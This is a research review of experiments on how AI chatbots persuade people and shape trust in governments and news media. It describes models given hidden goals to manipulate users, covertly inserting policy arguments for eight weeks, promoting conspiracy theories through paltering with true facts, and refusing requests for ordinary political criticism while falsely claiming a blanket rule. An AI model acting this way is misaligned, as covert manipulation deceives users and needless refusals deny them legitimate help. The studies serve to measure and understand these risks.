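The evidence suggests that citing facts is one effective way for a model to persuade, and that how much it helps depends on the model. This matters for trust because the messages that lowered it in earlier experiments were mostly accusations against a named institution. A chatbot told to make people doubt an election authority could support its accusations with twenty specific claims, several of them false. Any fall in trust would then be harder to interpret, because the user would have heard both good and bad reasons for it.

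### Open discussion and deliberate manipulation

Models can change people's views even when nobody tells them to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each discussed a policy topic with one of six models, and the instructions presented the model only as a discussion partner. The topics covered 65 proposals on matters such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbot regulation. A control group chatted about travel.

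About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on political proposals and 1.30 points on AI proposals. These averages count movement in either direction and do not subtract the control group's movement. They therefore include people who answered a little differently the second time, and are not comparable with the effects of deliberate persuasion.

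To judge whether the influence was good, the researchers compared it with four deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens answer the same questions before and after reading balanced briefings, discussing proposals in small groups and questioning experts. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models, and the control group showed no such pattern. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls and not after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users too readily, and more often than people with opposing views do.

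In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India make a decision about public policy, money or health with help from Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the user to oppose a policy or to put more money into a risky fund. For some participants, they explicitly told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For others, they gave it the same goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive. The control group read one-sided information cards.

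On public policy, 31% of people who read cards arguing against their initial view switched sides. Among those who talked with the model, 46% switched when it had no instructions to manipulate and about 49% when it did, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was more effective on investments, where more than 60% switched, compared with 35% of card readers. It worked poorly on health, where the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Participants who discussed policy with the model were also more likely to sign a petition for its side, but not measurably more likely to donate money to it.

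The manipulative version used at least one of eight listed techniques in 30% of its policy responses, and the other version did so in 9%, but their results were nearly the same. Researchers therefore can't measure how much a model changes beliefs by counting manipulative phrases. The counts are also uncertain because another AI model made them. That model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with ordinary raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

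### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants discussed the topic. In ordinary use, it may never come up. An operator could try to force it, as seems to have happened in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, so a subtler operator would wait until the topic fit the conversation.

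In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice conversations and a daily news digest, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and gave them four weeks to get used to the service. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

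The first group, of 1,422 people, used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular unconditional payments to everyone. Whenever a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two of this argument, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted. The second and third groups used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, but members of the third also had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up in a chat about money or work.

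The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the campaign's effect would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the conversation's by 21.

The covert effect was probably not zero. It narrowly passed the preregistered one-sided statistical test, and plausible values range from 0 to 0.07 SD. The weekly surveys during the campaign detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

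Neither weak models nor secrecy explains this result. In a separate experiment, a single conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Hidden persuasion also moved attitudes in a trial before the main experiment, in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to present social media as good for mental health. The effect was 0.17 SD compared with a balanced version of the chatbot, and 0.10 SD three weeks later.

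This is partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of conversations.

The rarity of covert arguments can't fully explain the small effect. Even if the entire effect came from people who received at least one, it would be only 0.068 SD among them. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their views changed no more. The remarks were also short, with the sentences naming UBI totaling 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

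Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before being surveyed. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10 SD. This comparison is not randomised, since people chose what to talk about.

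Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. If it faded as the effects did in the British study, it would have fallen from ten times the covert effect to four times, or about 0.14 SD, after a month.

People in the covert campaign group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case, although they did not use it measurably less during the eight weeks.

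### The debate over real-world influence

Sceptics argue that the laboratory results overstate the danger because few people want to talk politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues say this of their own findings, and Velez and colleagues cite a September 2026 essay by Felix Simon suggesting that everyday opportunities for persuasion may be scarce. Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 supports the sceptics. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in one in ten thousand. The people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

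A company that wanted more influence would have to make its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue more forcefully, and either change would make the attempt easier to detect. Outsiders can send the chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers start to favor one side.

The covert chatbot may have been unusually restrained, since it mentioned UBI in only about one in nine of the conversations that offered an opening. A determined operator could train a model to persuade instead of just adding an instruction, or could feed it slanted sources, and Velez and colleagues accept that both might have larger effects. But they chose an issue on which people are easy to move and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably made persuasion easier than usual.

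A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if the persuasion reached enough voters. But the estimate for the hypothetical vote was too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and arguments reaching both parties' supporters could cancel out.

A stronger reply is that people can run influence operations without owning a popular chatbot. They could run accounts that argue with people already discussing politics online, instead of waiting for an opening in somebody's chat about recipes. The laboratory effects may be a better guide to those conversations than the field experiment, though it is unknown how many people would keep talking for nine minutes without being paid.

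On present evidence, the sceptics are right about an operator who quietly pushes one policy through a general-purpose chatbot. Their argument is weaker for subjects that users raise themselves. In the same Anthropic analysis, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one on these subjects about every two weeks on average.

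### Where trust appears in these studies

None of the six studies reports a change in trust in government or news media as a main result. The trust they do measure is mostly trust in AI.

| Study | Instruction to the model | Main outcome | Effect | Trust measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuade on one of 707 issues | Agreement, 0–100 | 9.4 points | In AI, as background information |
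| Lin and colleagues | Argue for a candidate | Vote intention | 2–3 percentage points (US), 6–10 (Canada, Poland) | Not a main outcome |
| Chen and colleagues | Persuade on one of two policies | Share on the model's side | 14–20 percentage points (first experiment) | Not a main outcome |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Discuss a topic | Position, 0–10 | 0.9–1.3 points in either direction | In chatbots, before the conversation |
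| Akbulut and colleagues | Pursue a hidden goal | Switching sides on a policy | 46–49%, compared with 31% for cards | In AI, afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues | Argue covertly for eight weeks, or openly once | Support for UBI | 0.034 SD or 0.36 SD | In the chatbot service |

Trust in AI and trust in institutions can move in opposite directions. A user might trust a chatbot more because it seems to reveal what newspapers leave out. The finding of no measurable change in trust reported by Velez and colleagues is about trust in the chatbot service. People in the covert group trusted it about as much as other participants did. That result doesn't show whether their trust in Congress or their local paper changed.

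The DeepMind study came closest to the subject of trust in news media. Some of its American participants discussed whether the government should stop funding the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. The cards shown to the control group included the arguments that Republicans trust these broadcasters less than Democrats do and that their users trust them a great deal. Participants were thinking about how much to trust a news organisation, but the researchers recorded only their views on its funding. Someone could have finished the conversation still supporting the subsidy but trusting the reporting less, like the woman in the second-homes tax example.

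One of the eight manipulative techniques in that study, which the researchers call inducing doubt in one's environment, includes questioning the reliability of information from institutions such as the news media. People were more likely to change their beliefs about the policy in conversations where the model used this technique, whereas appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. This is only a correlation, and the model may have criticised other sources mostly with users who were already receptive. But it suggests that a model trained to persuade people could learn to disparage the news media even if nobody intended it.

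In the field experiment's trial on social media, one of the five questions asked whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. Participants' agreement with this fell by 0.19 SD in the group with the slanted chatbot. It was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later, when the overall effect on attitudes had shrunk to 0.06 SD and was no longer statistically significant. The change in this belief about experts seems to have lasted at least as long as the change in the opinions the chatbot was arguing about. However, this is only one question, and it measured what people believe scientists think, not whether they consider scientists honest.

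### Why the UBI result does not settle the question

The field experiment tested how well a chatbot can covertly change people's stance on one issue. The partisan homepages lowered people's trust but left their political views much as they were. If a chatbot did the same, a survey about UBI would not detect it.

A chatbot must also get far more chances to comment on institutions than on a particular economic policy such as UBI, although nobody has counted them. Any question about the news lets it comment on the outlet that reported the story, and any question about taxes or benefits lets it comment on the agency responsible. The service that Velez and colleagues built displayed news stories every day and marked the source of each claim it found on the web, so its chatbot could have criticised a news organisation without changing the subject.

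Short remarks about an institution can also have an effect. The four tweets alleging election fraud had more than four times the effect of the whole UBI campaign, measured in standard deviations. But the researchers measured the tweets' effect within minutes, so timing probably explains some of the difference.

There are also reasons to expect a small effect on trust. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because most people have no settled opinion on it. Many Americans, however, have firm, partisan opinions about the news media, and most people's political trust changes little over the years. People would also easily notice a chatbot that kept belittling a newspaper, especially if they read that newspaper. A large shift is therefore unlikely for most users, but a shift of the size seen in the homepage experiment is still possible.

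A similar field experiment could settle much of this by giving the chatbot a covert instruction about a news outlet and asking participants how much they trust that outlet. Velez and colleagues measured trust in their own service precisely enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 SD. The same precision for a news outlet would make it possible to detect a shift in trust much smaller than the effect of those four tweets.

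## Experiments in which AI conversations touch on institutions

At least one experiment on chatbot conversations has measured trust in a public institution as a main outcome. It tested whether a chatbot could protect Americans' confidence in their national election, and confidence rose slightly. No published experiment seems to have measured, as its main outcome, how much talking to an AI lowers people's trust in their own government or news media. The closest evidence comes from a British study that measured trust as a secondary outcome and from experiments on conspiracy theories, many of which accuse governments of secret crimes.

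### A chatbot that defended an election

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, surveyed 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the November 2024 presidential election. They tested prebunking, or refuting a false claim before people come across it. About nine in ten participants talked to a GPT-4o chatbot. The rest read an article that GPT-4o had written with the same information.

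In the treatment group, the chatbot or article refuted rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. In the control group, it covered making a plan to vote and the voting rights of people convicted of serious crimes. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours on their topic. The experiment therefore measured how well people's confidence held up after they read accusations, and the same chatbot might have had a different effect on people who had not just read anything alarming.

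The treatment lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It also added 0.16 points, on a similar scale, to people's confidence that ballots across the country would be accurately cast and counted. Both effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Republicans started with much less confidence than Democrats (5.8 compared with 8.4) and gained the most, about a quarter of a point.

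Linegar and colleagues surveyed 4,385 of the same people again about a week after the election. Agreement with the rumours was still 0.20 points lower in the treatment group, but the difference in election confidence had shrunk to 0.08 points and could be due to chance.

Trump's victory had changed confidence far more than the chatbot had. Just before the election, Republicans were slightly less confident than otherwise similar Democrats, and afterwards they were 0.8 points more confident. Such a large swing makes a small effect hard to detect, so the chatbot's gain in confidence may have faded or may have persisted undetected.

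The gain was also narrow. People did not become measurably more confident that officials would count their own ballot or their county's ballots correctly. This makes sense, because the rumours were about fraud large enough to swing whole states. Beliefs about fraud changed more broadly. Participants' belief in the rumours on the topic their conversation had not covered also fell, by about half a point, and most of this drop remained at the follow-up.

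Nearly a third of the people assigned to talk to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. Leaving out everyone who barely engaged raises the effect on the rumours from 0.32 to 0.46 points, but the effect on election confidence only from 0.16 to 0.18. This comparison is not fully randomised, because slightly fewer people in the treatment group engaged. Still, it suggests that fuller conversations changed people's beliefs about the rumours more than their confidence in the election.

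The main estimates combine the chatbot group with the article group, which was too small to reveal a modest difference between the two. Confidence in government was only a secondary outcome and does not appear among the main results. The experiment shows that a short conversation can shift trust in an institution, but the gain of 0.16 points came from defending an election and is weak evidence of how much trust a chatbot could destroy by attacking one.

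### Researching politics with an ordinary chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are looking for information, and the model has no instruction to defend or attack anyone. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of use. The research was done at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. 1,147 British residents each researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and others an internet search engine.

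Participants rated statements about all four topics before and after the conversations, including whether they trusted politicians to tell the truth about immigration or the mainstream media to report accurately on it. Other statements covered the same kind of trust in experts, the internet and AI systems. Each trust statement had a matching distrust statement, so people who tend to agree with everything would not appear especially trusting.

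Trust did not clearly change. The estimate was of slightly higher trust on the topics people had researched, but it was compatible with no change, and the results for chatbots and search engines were very similar. Research with either tool made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, and it moved their political opinions in a progressive direction. By contrast, the partisan homepages lowered trust but left most opinions unchanged.

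In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle and colleagues similarly found that AI-written arguments moderated some people's positions but had weaker and less consistent effects on their tolerance of political opponents.

The British result is reassuring about ordinary use, but it could easily hide a fall in institutional trust. The analysis combined all five targets, so lower trust in politicians and higher trust in AI systems could cancel out. It also compared the topics each person had researched with those they had not. If reading about immigration made someone distrust politicians on every subject, their ratings would fall equally for both sets of topics, and the comparison would not show the fall. Analysing each institution separately and comparing whole groups of people would be more informative.

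In a second study, 1,711 people talked to GPT-4o, either in its ordinary form or with an instruction to flatter their existing views or to argue for one side. Their beliefs in true and false statements changed by about the same amount with each version. But the instruction to argue for one side allowed only true information and logical arguments, and it concerned the issues themselves. The study therefore gives little indication of what would happen if someone told a chatbot to disparage politicians or journalists.

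Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 people just after Britain's general election in July 2024. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had recently used a chatbot for information on politics or current affairs. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that very few conversations concern elections, because someone may ask a chatbot about politics only once a month, among many conversations about other things.

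A trial in Benin should provide better evidence on trust. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, registered a plan to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presidential election of April 2026. One group would get free access to a general-purpose chatbot through the messaging service WhatsApp, a second would get the same chatbot and a fact-checking one, and a third would get neither. Institutional trust is one of the main outcomes they plan to measure.

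The students can use the chatbots as much or as little as they like for several weeks, so the trial will test the effect of access rather than of one assigned conversation. Because the control group receives no chatbot, a fall in trust could come from the chatbot's comments on institutions or from students following the election more closely. The researchers will need the chatbots' logs to tell these apart. The trial is due to end in June 2027.

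### Conspiracy theories about the government

Many conspiracy theories are accusations against a government, so a person who comes to believe one usually also expects less honesty from that government. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well a chatbot could create and remove such beliefs.

In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated its chance of being true between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating the theory again.

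The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all safeguards, and the second used the standard model. The third used the standard model with an added instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | Accuracy of claims (for / against) |
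|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | up 13.7 points | down 12.1 points | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | up 11.9 points | down 12.9 points | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | up 4.8 points | down 11.2 points | 90 / 91 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard GPT-4o followed the instruction to promote a theory as readily as the altered version did.

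One participant was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The version without safeguards endorsed the theory in its first reply. It described alleged spraying programmes, supposedly classified documents, and laboratory tests that had found metals in the air. The participant was mildly concerned at first, then became alarmed about harm to people and animals, and finally wrote that everyone needed to stand up to people in power. Their belief in the theory rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

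Few participants changed their minds this much, with 8% moving 40 points or more towards a theory and 16% moving that far away from one. But the conversation shows how a doubt about aircraft can turn into anger at the authorities. Nobody asked this participant how much they trusted the government, the air force or atmospheric scientists, so it is unknown whether the anger affected their trust in any of them.

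The 13.7-point increase equals 1.18 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.147 SD for the four election fraud tweets. It looks so much larger mostly because everyone in the sample started between 25 and 75, which made the SD only about 12 points. Velez and colleagues cite an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs.

The experiments also had no control group with a neutral conversation. This matters little for the main result, because people randomly assigned to hear opposite sides differed by about 25 points, but it matters more for small changes in other beliefs.

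Among the 56 participants in the first experiment who chose a theory about election manipulation, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points. Arguments against it lowered belief by 5.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Suspicion about elections may be easier to create than to remove, which would fit the weak effect of corrections on people who had read the fraud tweets, but the group is too small to be confident about this.

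### Spillover to other beliefs, and to trust in AI

Participants also completed a 15-item questionnaire about common conspiracy beliefs before and after the conversation. Several of the items allege that governments secretly harm or deceive their citizens. Scores rose slightly when the chatbot had argued for a participant's chosen theory and fell slightly when it had argued against it. Most participants had never discussed these other claims with the chatbot, so the effect spilled over from the theory they did discuss. The pattern appeared with all three versions of the model.

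This is the closest the experiments come to measuring institutional trust, but the questionnaire is a poor substitute for a trust question. Someone can think the tax office is incompetent and unfair without believing that the government murders people in secret. A person could also score higher by agreeing with items about extraterrestrials. The spillover analysis was exploratory, so researchers should repeat it with separate questions about named institutions before relying on it.

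At the same time, trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the version without safeguards argued for a theory, and by 0.37 points after it argued against one. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, but about equally unbiased. Everyone had chosen a theory they half believed, so the first chatbot confirmed a suspicion while the second challenged it.

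A satisfaction survey would not show an operator that a chatbot had misled its users, because users would rate that chatbot higher than one that had not misled them.

It is less clear whether this extra trust makes the next conversation more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) pooled three experiments in which AI argued against conspiracy theories, with 2,594 participants. Each extra point of trust in AI on the seven-point scale was associated with a further drop in belief of about two points. But Costello and colleagues found no consistent link between people's initial trust in AI and how much they changed their minds. The association in the pooled data may also arise because people who trust AI more differ from others in ways that make them easier to persuade.

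### Accurate claims and corrections

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the average increase in belief by about 60%, from 11.9 to 4.8 points, while arguments against the theories worked almost as well as before. Some of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of cases in which the model failed to argue for the theory as the researchers had asked. Often it started arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

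Based on the averages, the remaining conversations still raised belief by about 8 points, roughly a third less than with the standard model. Costello and colleagues report a 67% reduction for these conversations, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. With either figure, a model that stuck to accurate claims could still increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory.

It did so by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It could emphasise suspicious details, leave out context, or put two unrelated facts side by side. A fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find nothing wrong. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard model, arguments for the theories raised belief by 9.7 points.

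A chatbot could do the same to the national broadcaster in the second-homes tax example. It could list eight real reporting errors from the past decade, all about taxes, and never mention the corrections or the thousands of accurate reports. The woman would learn nothing false, but she would think she had more reason to distrust the broadcaster than she really did. The accuracy instruction would not prevent this unless the model also had to give a representative picture.

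Later models may be less likely to argue for a conspiracy theory when instructed to. In a further experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of cases and mostly argued against the theory instead. The results with GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to what a user of a newer commercial model would encounter. They remain relevant to influence operations, because people who run their own models can remove the safeguards. A model that refuses to claim that the government staged a terrorist attack may also still argue that a public broadcaster is biased, which is an ordinary political opinion.

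Corrections worked well in these experiments. After the version without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

This result has two limitations. The correction came within minutes, and participants were explicitly told they had been deceived, which will rarely happen to people who use a slanted chatbot at home. Participants re-rated only their chosen theory and did not repeat the general questionnaire or the question about trusting AI. A person may have stopped believing the chemtrails theory but kept a stronger suspicion that the government hides things, much as readers of the corrected fraud tweets stayed less confident in elections.

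### When the chatbot and the news disagree

Experiments on chatbots and news mostly measure whom people believe about a story. In *Feeds of Distrust*, Govers, Pareek and colleagues (2025) had people read an online news article and then discuss it with an AI chatbot. Both the article and the chatbot favoured a particular side of the issue. Participants were far more likely to adopt a biased chatbot's narrative.

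The experiment bears directly on news media because people increasingly get their news through AI summaries of articles. But a reader who sides with a chatbot over a newspaper on one story may still trust the newspaper. If she sided with the chatbot every day, she might reasonably conclude that the paper was usually wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether people draw that conclusion.

A chatbot's verdict can also change how much people trust a headline. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), trust in true headlines rose by about one point on the study's scale when the chatbot correctly called them true. Wrong verdicts also shifted trust, but less. A chatbot that wrongly rejected accurate headlines would therefore make people worse at telling reliable from unreliable news, at least for those headlines.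 Testing whether it also damaged the outlet's reputation would have required showing the outlet's name and asking about its other reporting.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive and lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by about 0.10 SD.

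The warning in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reduced the chatbot's influence without showing that anything it had said was wrong, much like a politician's attack on a newspaper. A chatbot that people associate with the other party would probably also do less damage to their trust in the courts or the press.

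## How AI models describe governments and news media when nobody asks them to persuade

In most of the chatbot experiments, researchers told the models what to argue. Audits test what models write by default. Researchers send the same questions to several models and grade the answers against a standard, such as expert ratings or the model's answers about another country. An audit can show that a model describes an institution too harshly or too kindly, but it can't show that anyone trusts the institution less afterwards, because it has no human participants.

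No published audit seems to have counted how often models disparage a user's own government or news media when the user asked about something else. Existing audits measure how models rate institutions, whether they will criticise those institutions on request, which outlets they cite, and how accurately they report what an outlet published.

### Ratings of press freedom

Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, used multiple-choice and open-ended questions to have six models (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon) rate press freedom in 180 countries. They compared the scores with the World Press Freedom Index, published by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

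All six models rated most countries as less free than the index does. On a 100-point scale, the average gap was about 17 points for ChatGPT and just under 6 for DeepSeek, which came closest to the index.

The error was larger for freer countries. According to the paper's regression estimates, ChatGPT rated a country scoring 30 on the index about 12 points too low and a country scoring 80 about 21 points too low. The error increased most steeply for Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, which was roughly right about a country scoring 30 but 33 points too low for one scoring 80.

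Loaiza and colleagues think the models' training text explains this. Journalists in free countries can publish complaints about censorship, meddling owners and political pressure, and AI companies train models on those complaints. Where a government suppresses such reports, a model has less criticism to learn from. Part of the pattern could also arise if models give scores near the middle of the scale when they are uncertain, which would pull high scores down. But that would not explain why ChatGPT also underrated unfree countries.

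Five of the six models rated their home country higher than they would have rated a similar country elsewhere. The exception was Mistral, a French company's model. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above China's score on the index. The American models' bias was milder. ChatGPT rated the United States about 8 points higher than its usual pattern predicts, which offset only part of its usual underrating.

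Readers who believe their country's press freedom is low have reason to expect less honest news, because a low rating implies that someone other than the editors decides what appears. A Norwegian who asked ChatGPT how free her country's newspapers are would probably get too pessimistic an answer, and an American would get a somewhat less pessimistic one. But few people ask for a score out of 100, and Loaiza and colleagues used a single index and did not systematically vary the wording of their questions, so the gaps might be smaller in an ordinary conversation about the news.

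### Criticism of governments on request

In July 2026, news outlets covered a study of political criticism under headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The original report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), supports a narrower conclusion than that headline suggests. It was published by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions.

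The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026, they sent seven requests in English to ten models from six companies. Each request named a leader, an office, a governing institution or the government as a whole. The researchers repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

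Two of the requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a restrictive country and 14% when it was in a permissive one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the largest gaps, at 59% and 16%, while Grok 4 Fast never refused. In all five attempts, Claude wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles, but it never wrote one against Xi Jinping. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it did not produce such material about any political leader.

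These refusals matter for free expression, but they reveal little about what models write by default, because the user had asked for criticism.

Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the authorities had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against them, and whether the user should support them. The models declined 41% of these requests for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of permissive countries. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk, which suggests concern for the user's safety more than approval of the regime. The opinions therefore do not fit the idea that chatbots are generally more critical of democracies.

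Some models gave mostly unfavourable opinions of nearly every government. Only 3% of Grok 4 Fast's 31 opinions on American authorities were favourable, compared with 2% of 59 on Chilean authorities, none of 60 on Turkish authorities and about half of those on Taiwanese authorities. A model that judges almost every government unfavourably could make people distrust governments indiscriminately, as cynics do. But there are good reasons to protest against nearly any government, and the researchers asked for one-word verdicts, so these percentages probably exaggerate how negative a normal answer would be.

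### State media in the training text

If models learn how to describe a government from the text available about it, a government that controls its press also influences the models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) reports six linked studies that tested this, five of which concern China.

The researchers first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models. They compared its Chinese documents with newspaper articles that the government had scripted and with articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with this material, which is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.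 Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would leave most of them in.

Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of state media text in commercial models. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and checked whether it could complete them. The models completed 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general.

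They then ran an experiment to see what such text does to a model. They took Llama 2 13b, a freely available model with little Chinese in its training data, and trained further versions of it on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- a random sample of other Chinese web text

The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared the answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. Training on the other documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on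 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but the effect is probably smaller in commercial models. The researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. A commercial model is trained on the same articles mixed in with far more text, and its developer then trains it further.

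Even so, the commercial models' answers were consistent with the experiment. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance. Other models showed the same pattern, including with questions real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

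The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Denmark. The researchers asked AI models roughly 134 questions about each country's politics, both in that language and in English, and another AI model judged which answer was more favorable to those in power. The less free a country's media, the more often the local-language answer was more favorable. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the analysis with newer models and 38 countries and found a very strong correlation of −0.89. The pattern remained despite better models and two more years of safety work.

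The comparison between countries cannot prove that state media are the cause, because languages differ in many other ways. The training experiment makes this explanation much more convincing, at least for China.

The result suggests that local-language answers could raise users' trust in their own institutions in some countries and lower it in others. People who ask about their government in the language of an unfree country may get a more flattering answer than they would in English, and may come to trust that government more than they should. In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models in the original study were about equally favourable in English and the local language, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the local language. The GPT pattern fits the press-freedom ratings, since a free press produces a lot of criticism for models to learn from. A less favourable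 answer may also be more accurate, but the audit did not measure accuracy.

Counting refusals can miss this kind of slant. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, mostly with pictures of politically sensitive subjects such as the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer while answers that promoted the government's account became more common, so counting only refusals would have made the models appear to be improving. Users can tell when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when a fluent answer leaves something out.

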